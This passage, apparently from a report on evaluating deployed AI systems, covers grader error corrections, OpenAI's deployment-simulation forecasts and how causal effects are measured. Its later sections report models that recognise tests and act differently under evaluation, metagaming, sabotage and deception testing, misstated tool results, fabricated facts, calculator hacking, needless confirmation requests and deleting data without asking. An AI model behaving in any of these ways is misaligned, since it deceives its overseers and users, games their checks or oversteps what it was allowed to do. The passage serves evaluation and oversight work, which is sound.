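Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An AI grader scored its conversations for intent, brand voice and personalisation. Human reviewers read the same conversations in full and found nine recurring problems in one batch, of which the grader had caught two. In another batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the grader had flagged nothing. These conversations are a fair test of the grader, but a program generated them, so they don't show how often real customers had problems.

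Many of the missed defects spanned several turns. One customer asked what was in the cart, then mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm anyway. A grader has to compare the allergy with the cart to judge the reply, and a tone score doesn't capture that. Half of the 30 recurring problems that the reviewers eventually confirmed fit no category in the standard.

The grader had flagged many of the defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about mishandled confirmations or carts, 113 of them under "brand voice". None had any effect, because the check that could block a release did not use the grader's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. An agency could make the same mistake with a dashboard that nobody uses to make decisions. Before launch, it can plant a few plainly wrong answers and see whether they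 are reported to anyone.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Even with a good standard, a grader misses some wrong answers and flags some acceptable ones. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers it passes. Caseworkers estimate both by labelling some answers without seeing the grader's labels, then comparing the two sets of labels.

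The flagged answers are a mixture of wrong answers that the grader caught and acceptable answers that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

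Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders. The paper estimates the share of correct answers instead of wrong ones, which swaps the roles of sensitivity and specificity but leaves the algebra unchanged. The correction requires a grader that does better than chance. A check like the coffee agent's, which cannot flag a bad answer, has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero.

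Suppose the grader flags 3.9% of 10,000 sampled answers, and its sensitivity is 90%. The raw figure is almost twice the limit, but the verdict depends on the specificity:

| Specificity | Calculation | Estimated error rate | G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | (0.039 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) | 2.2% | Missed |
| 97% | (0.039 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) | 1.0% | Met |

A difference of one percentage point in specificity reverses the verdict because nearly all the answers are acceptable. Wrongly flagging 3% of them instead of 2% adds almost 100 false flags, and there are only 100 or 200 true errors.

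Caseworkers might try to determine the grader's specificity by running it on 500 answers they have checked by hand and found acceptable. A grader with 98% specificity would wrongly flag about 10 of them, and one with 97% would wrongly flag about 15, so 12 flags would be quite possible with either. The 95% interval for the specificity would then run from about 95.9% to 98.6%, which is compatible both with almost no errors in the traffic and with an error rate of 2.8%.

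Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for both this uncertainty and the uncertainty from sampling the traffic. If the grader also caught 45 of 50 wrong answers that caseworkers had identified, the estimated error rate is 1.7%, with an interval from 0% to 3.2%. More than 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so grading a million answers instead of 10,000 would barely narrow the interval.

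To find those 500 acceptable answers, caseworkers would have had to read about 510 randomly chosen answers. They could have calculated the error rate directly from these, to within about 1.2 percentage points either side, without using the grader. Lee and colleagues work out when an AI grader improves on human labels alone, and a low error rate combined with a small hand-checked set makes an improvement less likely.

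The grader is more useful for deciding what people should read. It flagged 390 of the 10,000 answers, and caseworkers can check every one. About 194 of the flagged answers will be wrong if the specificity is 98%, and about 93 if it is 97%, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. Caseworkers must also read a random sample of the answers that the grader passed, to estimate how many errors it missed. If they confirm 93 errors among the flagged answers and find one more in 1,000 passed answers, even a pessimistic estimate of the missed errors leaves the total below 150, or 1.5%. If they confirm 194, the assistant is so close to the limit that the agency should report that it can't tell whether the assistant is within it, unless it is willing to pay for a larger sample. This is stratified sampling again, with the grader's label defining the groups.

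### When the grader's accuracy changes

The correction assumes that the grader is as accurate on the traffic as it was on the hand-checked answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs labelled by people, the model's sensitivity was 61 out of 70 and its specificity was 91 out of 94. The paper then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, stating that it assumed constant accuracy. It also resampled whole papers when calculating its intervals, because pairs from the same paper are not independent. The agency should likewise resample whole conversations, because an assistant that misunderstands a claimant's first question will often get the next three wrong too.

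Assuming that the grader's accuracy stays constant is particularly risky when the agency compares two versions of the assistant. Suppose the old version's error rate is 2%, and the grader has the usual 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, so it flags 3.8% of answers. The new version writes more fluently and has an error rate of 3%, but the grader flags only half of its errors and 1% of its acceptable answers, so the flagged rate falls to 2.5%. If the agency corrects that figure with the old sensitivity and specificity, it will report that the error rate fell from 2% to 0.5%, although it rose to 3%.

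Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind with real models. He compared two models on exam questions with known answers, using two other models as graders. The denominator of the correction, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is zero for a grader that does no better than chance and one for a perfect grader. On biology questions, one grader's value was 0.18 on the first model's answers and 0.53 on the second's, so sharing one set of hand-checked answers between the two models could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Maths questions caused much less trouble, so evaluators can't assume that a grader validated on one subject will do as well on another. Fiedler recommends checking the grader separately on each model, which requires more labelling but is hard to avoid when the agency wants to know whether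 an update helped.

### Why most flags for a rare failure are false

Imperfect specificity becomes a bigger problem as failures get rarer. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is dangerous, and a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. In a million conversations, the grader flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

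Such a grader is still useful for finding cases, since a person has to read only about 1,090 conversations to find 90 dangerous ones. But publishing its flagged rate as the prevalence would overstate the prevalence elevenfold. Dobi and colleagues similarly note that on Pinterest, if the prevalence is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% means that roughly half of the flagged content is not a violation. They therefore adjust the grader's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms. They also check the grader against the majority vote of three human labels before launching a measure, and send a random part of each day's sample to people. When the measured prevalence jumps, they treat the rise as suspect until specialists have looked at the posts responsible for most of it.

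### OpenAI's measurements of sensitive conversations

OpenAI has tried to measure rare behaviour of this kind in ChatGPT. In October 2025 it updated the default model to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes five steps. OpenAI mapped the types of potential harm and began to measure them using test questions, real conversations and user research. Outside experts reviewed its definitions and policies. OpenAI then trained the model and changed the product to reduce the harm, and kept measuring to check whether this had worked. Its detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describe good and bad responses.

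| | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in non-compliant responses in use, against the August version of GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses as judged by clinicians, against GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
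| Automated score on difficult test conversations, August to October | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

In the rows about responses, the first column covers wider mental health conversations. The definitions in the first two rows also differ slightly. For self-harm, the user figure counts explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

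OpenAI calls the prevalence figures its best estimates and warns that they may change materially. It says in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. A prevalence of 0.01% of messages is the same as the 1 in 10,000 in the worked example, but outsiders can't apply the correction because OpenAI doesn't report sensitivity or specificity.

The measurements are good evidence that the model improved, because production traffic, automated tests and clinicians' assessments all showed it and have different weaknesses. The size of the improvement is less certain. OpenAI used its taxonomies both to teach the model and to grade it, so the grader may have become more lenient towards the new model's style than the old one's. Ordinary grading errors could equally have hidden part of the gain. If the true failure rate fell from 10% to 2%, a grader with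 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity on both versions would show a fall of 65% rather than 80%.

Psychiatrists and psychologists provided a partly independent check by reviewing more than 1,800 responses in serious situations. They compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, so their percentages aren't a second estimate of the fall since August. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which is modest, since two people who each labelled 20% of responses undesirable at random would agree 68% of the time. Some disagreement is unavoidable because good clinicians differ about how to answer someone in crisis, but it limits how precisely anyone can estimate the share of responses that fell short.

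A larger gap is that OpenAI published neither the failure rate in use nor a level that it would consider acceptable, so readers can't tell whether the model met a goal. A 65% fall could take the failure rate from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that 1.2 million people a week, or 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, had conversations that indicated suicidal plans. If each received one response that mattered, a 7% failure rate would mean 84,000 bad responses a week, and 0.35% would mean 4,200. The test scores don't show the failure rate in use, because OpenAI selected conversations on which its earlier models did badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that error rates on those tests "are not representative of average production traffic".

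Without a stated criterion, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS was unfair because its false positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that it was fair because its scores were calibrated across groups. Similarly, a critic of ChatGPT could point to the number of people still getting bad responses, OpenAI could point to the fall in bad responses, and both could be right.

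### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI continued to measure how its models behaved in use. It explained in its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1 that these online measurements can detect changes in how people behave with a model, whereas its offline tests stay close to the worst case. An agency needs both, since a rare failure may not appear in a month's sample, and a worst-case test doesn't measure how often the worst case arises.

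The later updates relied mostly on tests. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentioned new evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health but gave no new production figures. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described training the model to notice risk that builds up gradually and using short notes to carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to another. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains for the default model were 39% and 52%, respectively. These results come from internal tests that OpenAI designed to be hard, and they too lack a baseline, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 60% safe responses to 90%, or from 10% to 15%.

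Scores for separate behaviours can also move in different directions. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its new voice model, GPT-Live-1, scored 0.96 on difficult self-harm prompts, up from 0.89 for the existing model, but scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from 0.88. Averaging the two behaviours would have shown a small improvement.

Common Sense Media, a child safety group, found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk, as Bonifacic reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026). Outside tests like these can prove that a failure happens, but only OpenAI can find out how often it happens to real teenagers, because outsiders cannot sample ChatGPT's traffic.

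### Ratings, complaints and reports

Users can tell a system's developers about failures that no grader was asked to find, but every method of collecting their feedback misses some users.

| Source | What it is good for | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled traffic | Estimating how often a known failure occurs | People who gave up before asking, and users of any excluded product |
| User ratings | Showing what users like or find annoying | People who never rate, and people who liked a wrong answer |
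| Complaints | Finding failures that someone wants put right | People who didn't notice the error or don't know how to complain |
| Aggregated individual reports | Finding patterns nobody had thought to look for | Groups that rarely report |
| Bulk analysis of conversations | Describing behaviour across many topics and languages | People who don't use the system, and anything that happens after the chat |

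User ratings are plentiful, but people may reward behaviour that the makers want to reduce, as the sycophancy in GPT-4o showed. For G1, the more serious problem is that many errors are invisible to the people they harm. If the assistant wrongly tells a claimant that she doesn't qualify, she may give it a thumbs-up and never apply.

Complaints can also mislead an agency about which group receives more wrong answers. At the error rates used earlier, 100,000 answers would include 900 wrong ones for English speakers and 1,100 for speakers of other languages. If English speakers complain about 1 error in 20 and the others about 1 in 100, the agency gets 45 complaints in English and 11 in other languages, and would wrongly conclude that the system makes more errors in English.

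*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic arrangement. Anyone affected by a particular system can report an experience that seemed wrong, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. A developer can fix the problem but may prefer to ignore it, while an outsider has less information but can apply public or legal pressure.

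This differs from a complaints desk because it combines the reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which has to respond. Researchers who analysed the complaints together found troubling trends, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from such analysis. By contrast, a hospital that collects clinicians' reports about an AI note-taker might learn that it tends to make mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule, which no single report would show. The hospital could then warn its staff and the developer. Incident databases don't serve this purpose either, because they mostly collect news stories about many different systems.

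Dai and colleagues know of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so they argue mostly from other fields and informal examples. They suggest that complaints about GPT-4o's flattery spread on social media partly because the examples were funny or shocking and the problem affected almost everyone. Reports of people developing delusions over weeks of chatting drew a less decisive response. A formal channel would help with failures that are less likely to spread on social media, but some people would still be more likely to report than others. Reports alone also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many people had the same experience and didn't report it. The agency could use reports to decide which failures to look for, then sample the traffic to measure how common they are.

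### Comparing conversations with intended values

Some developers analyse conversations in bulk without having staff read them one by one. An AI model labels or groups the conversations, and researchers work with the totals and short descriptions. Clio, a tool from Anthropic, groups similar conversations and has the company's Claude model name the groups. This can uncover uses that nobody would have thought to count, including ones that users wouldn't report because they were satisfied.

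In July 2026 Anthropic used a tool of this kind to study whether the values Claude expresses vary between models and languages. *Claude's values across models and languages* covers 309,815 conversations in which people gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a conflict with a friend. The sample drew equally from three models and the 20 most common languages. For each conversation, Claude marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, the response expressed. The researchers reduced the values to four scales, including one from warmth to rigour, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

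Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore get different impressions of how good it was. The differences between models were small compared with the variation between conversations, and the four scales together capture only 15% of the variation in values. Because each language has equal weight, the results are averages across languages and may not match the average user's experience.

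The grader may again be causing the difference. If Claude detects warmth more readily in Hindi than in Russian, its grades will show a gap even where a bilingual reader would see none. To rule this out, speakers of each language would have to label some conversations by hand, just as caseworkers would have to check the benefits assistant's grader separately for each language.

It is also unclear what result would count as a failure. Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, includes qualities such as warmth and honesty but doesn't specify how they should vary between languages. Anthropic acknowledges that the values vary in ways it "didn't deliberately choose", and that it doesn't yet know how much of the variation is desirable. To judge Claude's warmth in Hindi, for example, Anthropic would first have to ask Hindi speakers what they want. More extreme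 departures are easier to judge. In an earlier study, Anthropic found rare groups of conversations in which Claude expressed "dominance" or "amorality", the opposite of what its training aimed for. These values most likely appeared because users had deliberately bypassed Claude's safeguards.

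## Forecasting behaviour before release and checking the forecast afterwards

By the time the agency has measured how often the benefits assistant gives wrong answers in use, claimants have already received those answers. Suppose the makers now want to replace it with a new version. The agency would like to know the new version's error rate before anyone relies on it. Evaluators can forecast that rate before the release and check the forecast afterwards.

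A forecast written down in advance is stronger evidence than a figure interpreted afterwards, because people can more easily explain away a bad figure if they never said what they expected. If the evaluators forecast an error rate of 1.5% and it turns out to be 3%, they know that they misunderstood the assistant, the claimants or their own tests. If their forecasts have been right for several releases in a row, the agency has good reason to trust the next one, which it receives while it can still cancel the release.

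An accurate forecast doesn't mean the system met its goal. If the evaluators forecast 3% and are right, they understand the assistant well, but the assistant has still missed G1.

A forecast also has to have a real chance of being wrong. "Between 0% and 10%" would be right for almost any result. "The same as the last version" would also usually be right if versions rarely differ, so forecasters should check whether they can predict more accurately than that simple rule.

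### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI published a way of making such forecasts, which it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Evaluators draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
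2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.
4. The evaluators add any new kinds to their list and freeze the grader's instructions. The share of responses that the grader flags in each category is the forecast.
5. After release, the evaluators run the same graders on the new model's production traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

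For the benefits assistant, this would mean giving the new version several thousand real messages, including the misspelt and confused ones.

OpenAI's study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI restricts, such as harassment, and nine concern conduct, such as claiming to have finished a task the model did not do.

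The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues filed their forecasts and analysis methods in a public registry on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic, filed new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the production results the next day. They analysed the new forecasts, which were made after release but before anyone on the team had seen the results. This is nearly as good as forecasting before release, but GPT-5.4 had been in public use for weeks by then, and the team could have picked up hints about its behaviour.

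### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which uses real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. The two methods share nine categories. Across the three releases, a category's rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

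Three of the six misses on the difficult prompts concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the difficult extremism prompts, so the test could not show a change. Nine of the 13 cases are retrospective. Only four come from the GPT-5.4 forecasts, and the simulation got all four right.

Predicting the size of a rate is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically get a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were much further out:

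| Behaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

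The method did best in the first row, where the simulation predicted the threefold rise in the rate. It did worst in the last row, on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. That forecast was 21 times too low, whereas assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been about 3 times too low.

To compare the methods across all categories, Williams and colleagues used a standard score. If a forecast gives a probability p, and K of N sampled responses misbehave, then

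score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower log loss means a better forecast. If 30 of 1,000 answers are wrong, forecast error rates of 3%, 2% and 0.1% would have average log losses of 0.135, 0.137 and 0.208, so the penalty for a confident mistake is much larger than the small penalty for a near miss.

On this score, the simulation beat the assumption of unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study found no overall advantage (p = 0.66).

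Without one category, fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average. But preregistration is meant to stop people from dropping a category after seeing the result, even if they have a reason to distrust it. In this case there is one, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later model, says that the grader for fabricated facts has lower precision, meaning that more of its flags are false. Preregistration also exposed a mistake in the rate the team had registered for GPT-5.2's fabricated facts, which was 74 instead of 267.7. The error made the simulation look better, and the team corrected it after seeing the results.

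Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was closer than the no-change rule in 8 of those 11 categories, but in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most, but nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, and the no-change rule is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the categories that do. A better argument for the simulation is that the no-change rule never predicts a change. A developer relying on it would have had no warning that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results three times as often.

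In 6 of 9 categories, the simulation also scored better than estimates based on the difficult prompts (p = 0.047). The team fixed an error in those estimates after seeing the results, so it does not treat this as a confirmed finding.

The evidence for the audit is weaker. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before release, but the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's production traffic. They had calculated that their sample would almost certainly contain at least ten examples of anything that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 responses. They also assumed that the audit would detect anything that appeared ten times, but one success with a problem they already knew about can't establish that.

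### Unfaithful tests and changed traffic

A forecast can fail because the test environment differs from the real one or because people send the new model different messages. Evaluators can tell these causes apart after release by replaying the new model's own conversations in the test environment.

Suppose the agency forecasts an error rate of 1.0% for the new assistant, and the rate in use is 3.0%. The agency then replays, in the test environment, conversations from the new assistant's users and gets 1.2%. The threefold difference comes from changing the conversations, which raised the rate by a factor of 1.2, and moving from the test environment to the live website, which raised it by a factor of 2.5. The agency should look for a difference between the test copy and the website, such as an outdated rulebook on the live system. The two effects can also cancel, so a forecast will look perfect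 if one doubles the error rate and the other halves it.

When Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, they found that the test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main problem was that they generated the simulated responses with different software from the live service, which they have since fixed. This finding is encouraging because engineers can improve a test environment but can't control what people will ask.

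Changes in traffic mattered less for the worst errors, but they still suggest that evaluators should replay the most recent conversations rather than several months' worth. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also updating its system prompts during those weeks, so users did not cause all of this variation.

### Models that recognise tests

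Replaying real conversations may also help with models that detect tests and behave differently in them. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker recalls that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the first model they saw mention, unprompted, that it could be in a test. It did so in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

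Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in three ways, using conversations in which GPT-5.2 wrote the responses. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each conversation as real use or a test. Other graders searched the responding model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it.

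| | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Conventional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classes the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The detector relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Most of its mistakes on real traffic involved people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

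Telling a model to look for tests measures what it can recognise, which may be more than it considers while working. Recognition also matters more for some tests than for others. A model can pass an honesty test it recognises by being honest only during the test, but it still has to solve the problems in a maths competition it recognises. If the new benefits assistant answers 500 neatly typed test questions without inventing a rule, the agency has learned how it behaves when the questions look like an exam. The agency should trust results from replayed conversations more, and investigate if the assistant does noticeably worse on them.

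Newer models may still notice that they are being tested when a test replays real conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI defines serious misbehaviour as actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

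When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is some reassurance, but the exclusion only catches awareness that a model writes down, and OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's did. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

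### When the same grader makes both measurements

Using the same grader before and after release makes the two figures comparable, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. Suppose the grader misses half of the benefits assistant's wrong answers and never flags a correct one. If the new version's true error rate is 3% both in the simulation and in use, the measured rate is 1.5% both times. The forecast then looks perfect, and the assistant appears to meet its 2% limit when it actually exceeds it. The agency has confirmed that its simulation resembles real use, but not that the measured error rate is right. Caseworkers need to label some simulated and some real responses by hand so that the agency can correct both figures.

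A similar problem affects the categories that depend on a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's grader counts a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew the statement was untrue. If a new model wrote down less of its reasoning, the measured rate could fall in both the simulation and production. The forecast would be accurate even though users received as many fabrications as before.

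### What the simulation leaves out

OpenAI's forecasts cover only part of its traffic. Williams and colleagues used conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business customers, outside developers' products and any conversation with a file attached. If the benefits assistant's evaluators did the same, they would miss conversations in which claimants upload a confusing letter, and those may be the most likely to produce a wrong answer.

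The simulation also generates only one response per conversation, following earlier replies from the old model, so it can't show how a new model would change the conversation over several turns. For example, if a new model flattered people a little more with each reply, they might confide in it more. In preliminary experiments, though, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

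An AI agent that uses tools to edit files or send requests could do real damage if evaluators replayed its tasks on live systems, so OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' replies. That model has access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only versions of network services. Williams and colleagues tested the simulation on internal coding tasks by asking GPT-5.4 to pick the real continuation from a pair. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, with Sol as the judge, the figure was about 42%, so a newer judge could tell some of the simulated continuations from real ones.

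Replaying conversations cannot measure most rare failures. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A much smaller organisation could measure only much more common behaviour, so the agency could not use replayed conversations to check G3.

### Forecasts for later models

A forecast counts as a test only if someone later compares it with what happened. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that 0.056% of the new model's responses would break its harassment policy before any other safeguards acted. OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. By July, it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the card's forecasts with actual results. It promised to make such checks a priority in future. An agency can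 avoid this problem by keeping a working copy of the frozen graders and sampling rules until it has made the comparison.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so any bias common to both would largely cancel out. It forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall. Sexual content was forecast to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and bad responses on mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. These were the only changes in disallowed content that passed OpenAI's statistical test. The test was lenient, because OpenAI accepted up to a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category and did not correct for checking many categories.

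OpenAI also simulated its own staff using Sol as a coding agent, and predicted more serious overreach, such as deleting data without asking, than with GPT-5.5. When it monitored real use inside the company, it saw increases of similar size. This usefully confirms the prediction, although OpenAI used its own monitor to judge the behaviour in both cases.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

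Regulators and independent researchers, who can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, can use conversations that people have agreed to publish. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by users in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with three GPT-5-series models. The WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts using OpenAI's recent traffic. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

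Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in real use. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from very rare ones, but too imprecise to check a limit such as G1's. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to that in real use, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

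Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools as for the other categories. Most WildChat conversations are short, and 3% of the sample contained only a greeting. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misconduct categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

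Public conversations can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any response it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Petri tests for dangerous behaviour and WildChat is mostly ordinary chat, so both rankings may largely reflect common faults such as invented facts.

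GPT-5.4 may also have been biased towards OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge instead barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also from OpenAI and could have the same bias. A judge from another company would be a better check, and so would production figures from the other developers, which Sheahan and Carroll did not have.

A claimants' charity could similarly test the benefits assistant by collecting questions from claimants who agree to share them, putting them to each new version, and having its own advisers mark the answers. The agency could make the results more useful by publishing how closely the error rates in earlier replays of the same questions matched those in its private traffic.

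## Showing that the system caused the intended result

The agency could forecast the benefits assistant's error rate perfectly and still not know whether it had met G2, a gain of at least three days on average. Suppose claims took 40 days before the launch and 33 days afterwards, but the forty new caseworkers also started that month. Without the assistant, the same claims might have taken 38 days, or 33. Nobody can observe which, because each claim is processed only once. Evaluators have to estimate that figure from other claims, and the estimate depends heavily on which claims they choose.

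### Finding a fair comparison

The most reliable method is to assign the assistant at random. Each new claimant on the agency's website has an equal chance of seeing the assistant or the ordinary help page. Assignment doesn't depend on how organised, ill or good with computers a claimant is, so with enough claimants the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. The new caseworkers speed up both groups' claims, so any difference between the groups comes from either the assistant or luck, which the confidence interval allows for.

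Comparing claimants who use the assistant with those who don't works if helping one claimant doesn't affect another, but claimants share caseworkers. If the assistant's users send in complete forms, caseworkers may have more time for everyone else. Both groups' claims would then be settled faster, and the comparison would understate the gain. But if caseworkers settle the complete forms first and leave the rest for later, the other group's claims take longer and the comparison overstates the gain.

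The agency can avoid this by randomising caseworkers instead of claimants. Each caseworker's claimants then either all get the assistant or all go without it, so any time saved goes to claims in the same group. This method, called cluster randomisation, also suits tools that change how staff work, since a doctor who has learned from an AI tool's warnings can't forget them for the next patient. But there are far fewer caseworkers than claimants, so one group could easily get more of the fast caseworkers by chance. The study therefore needs more claims.

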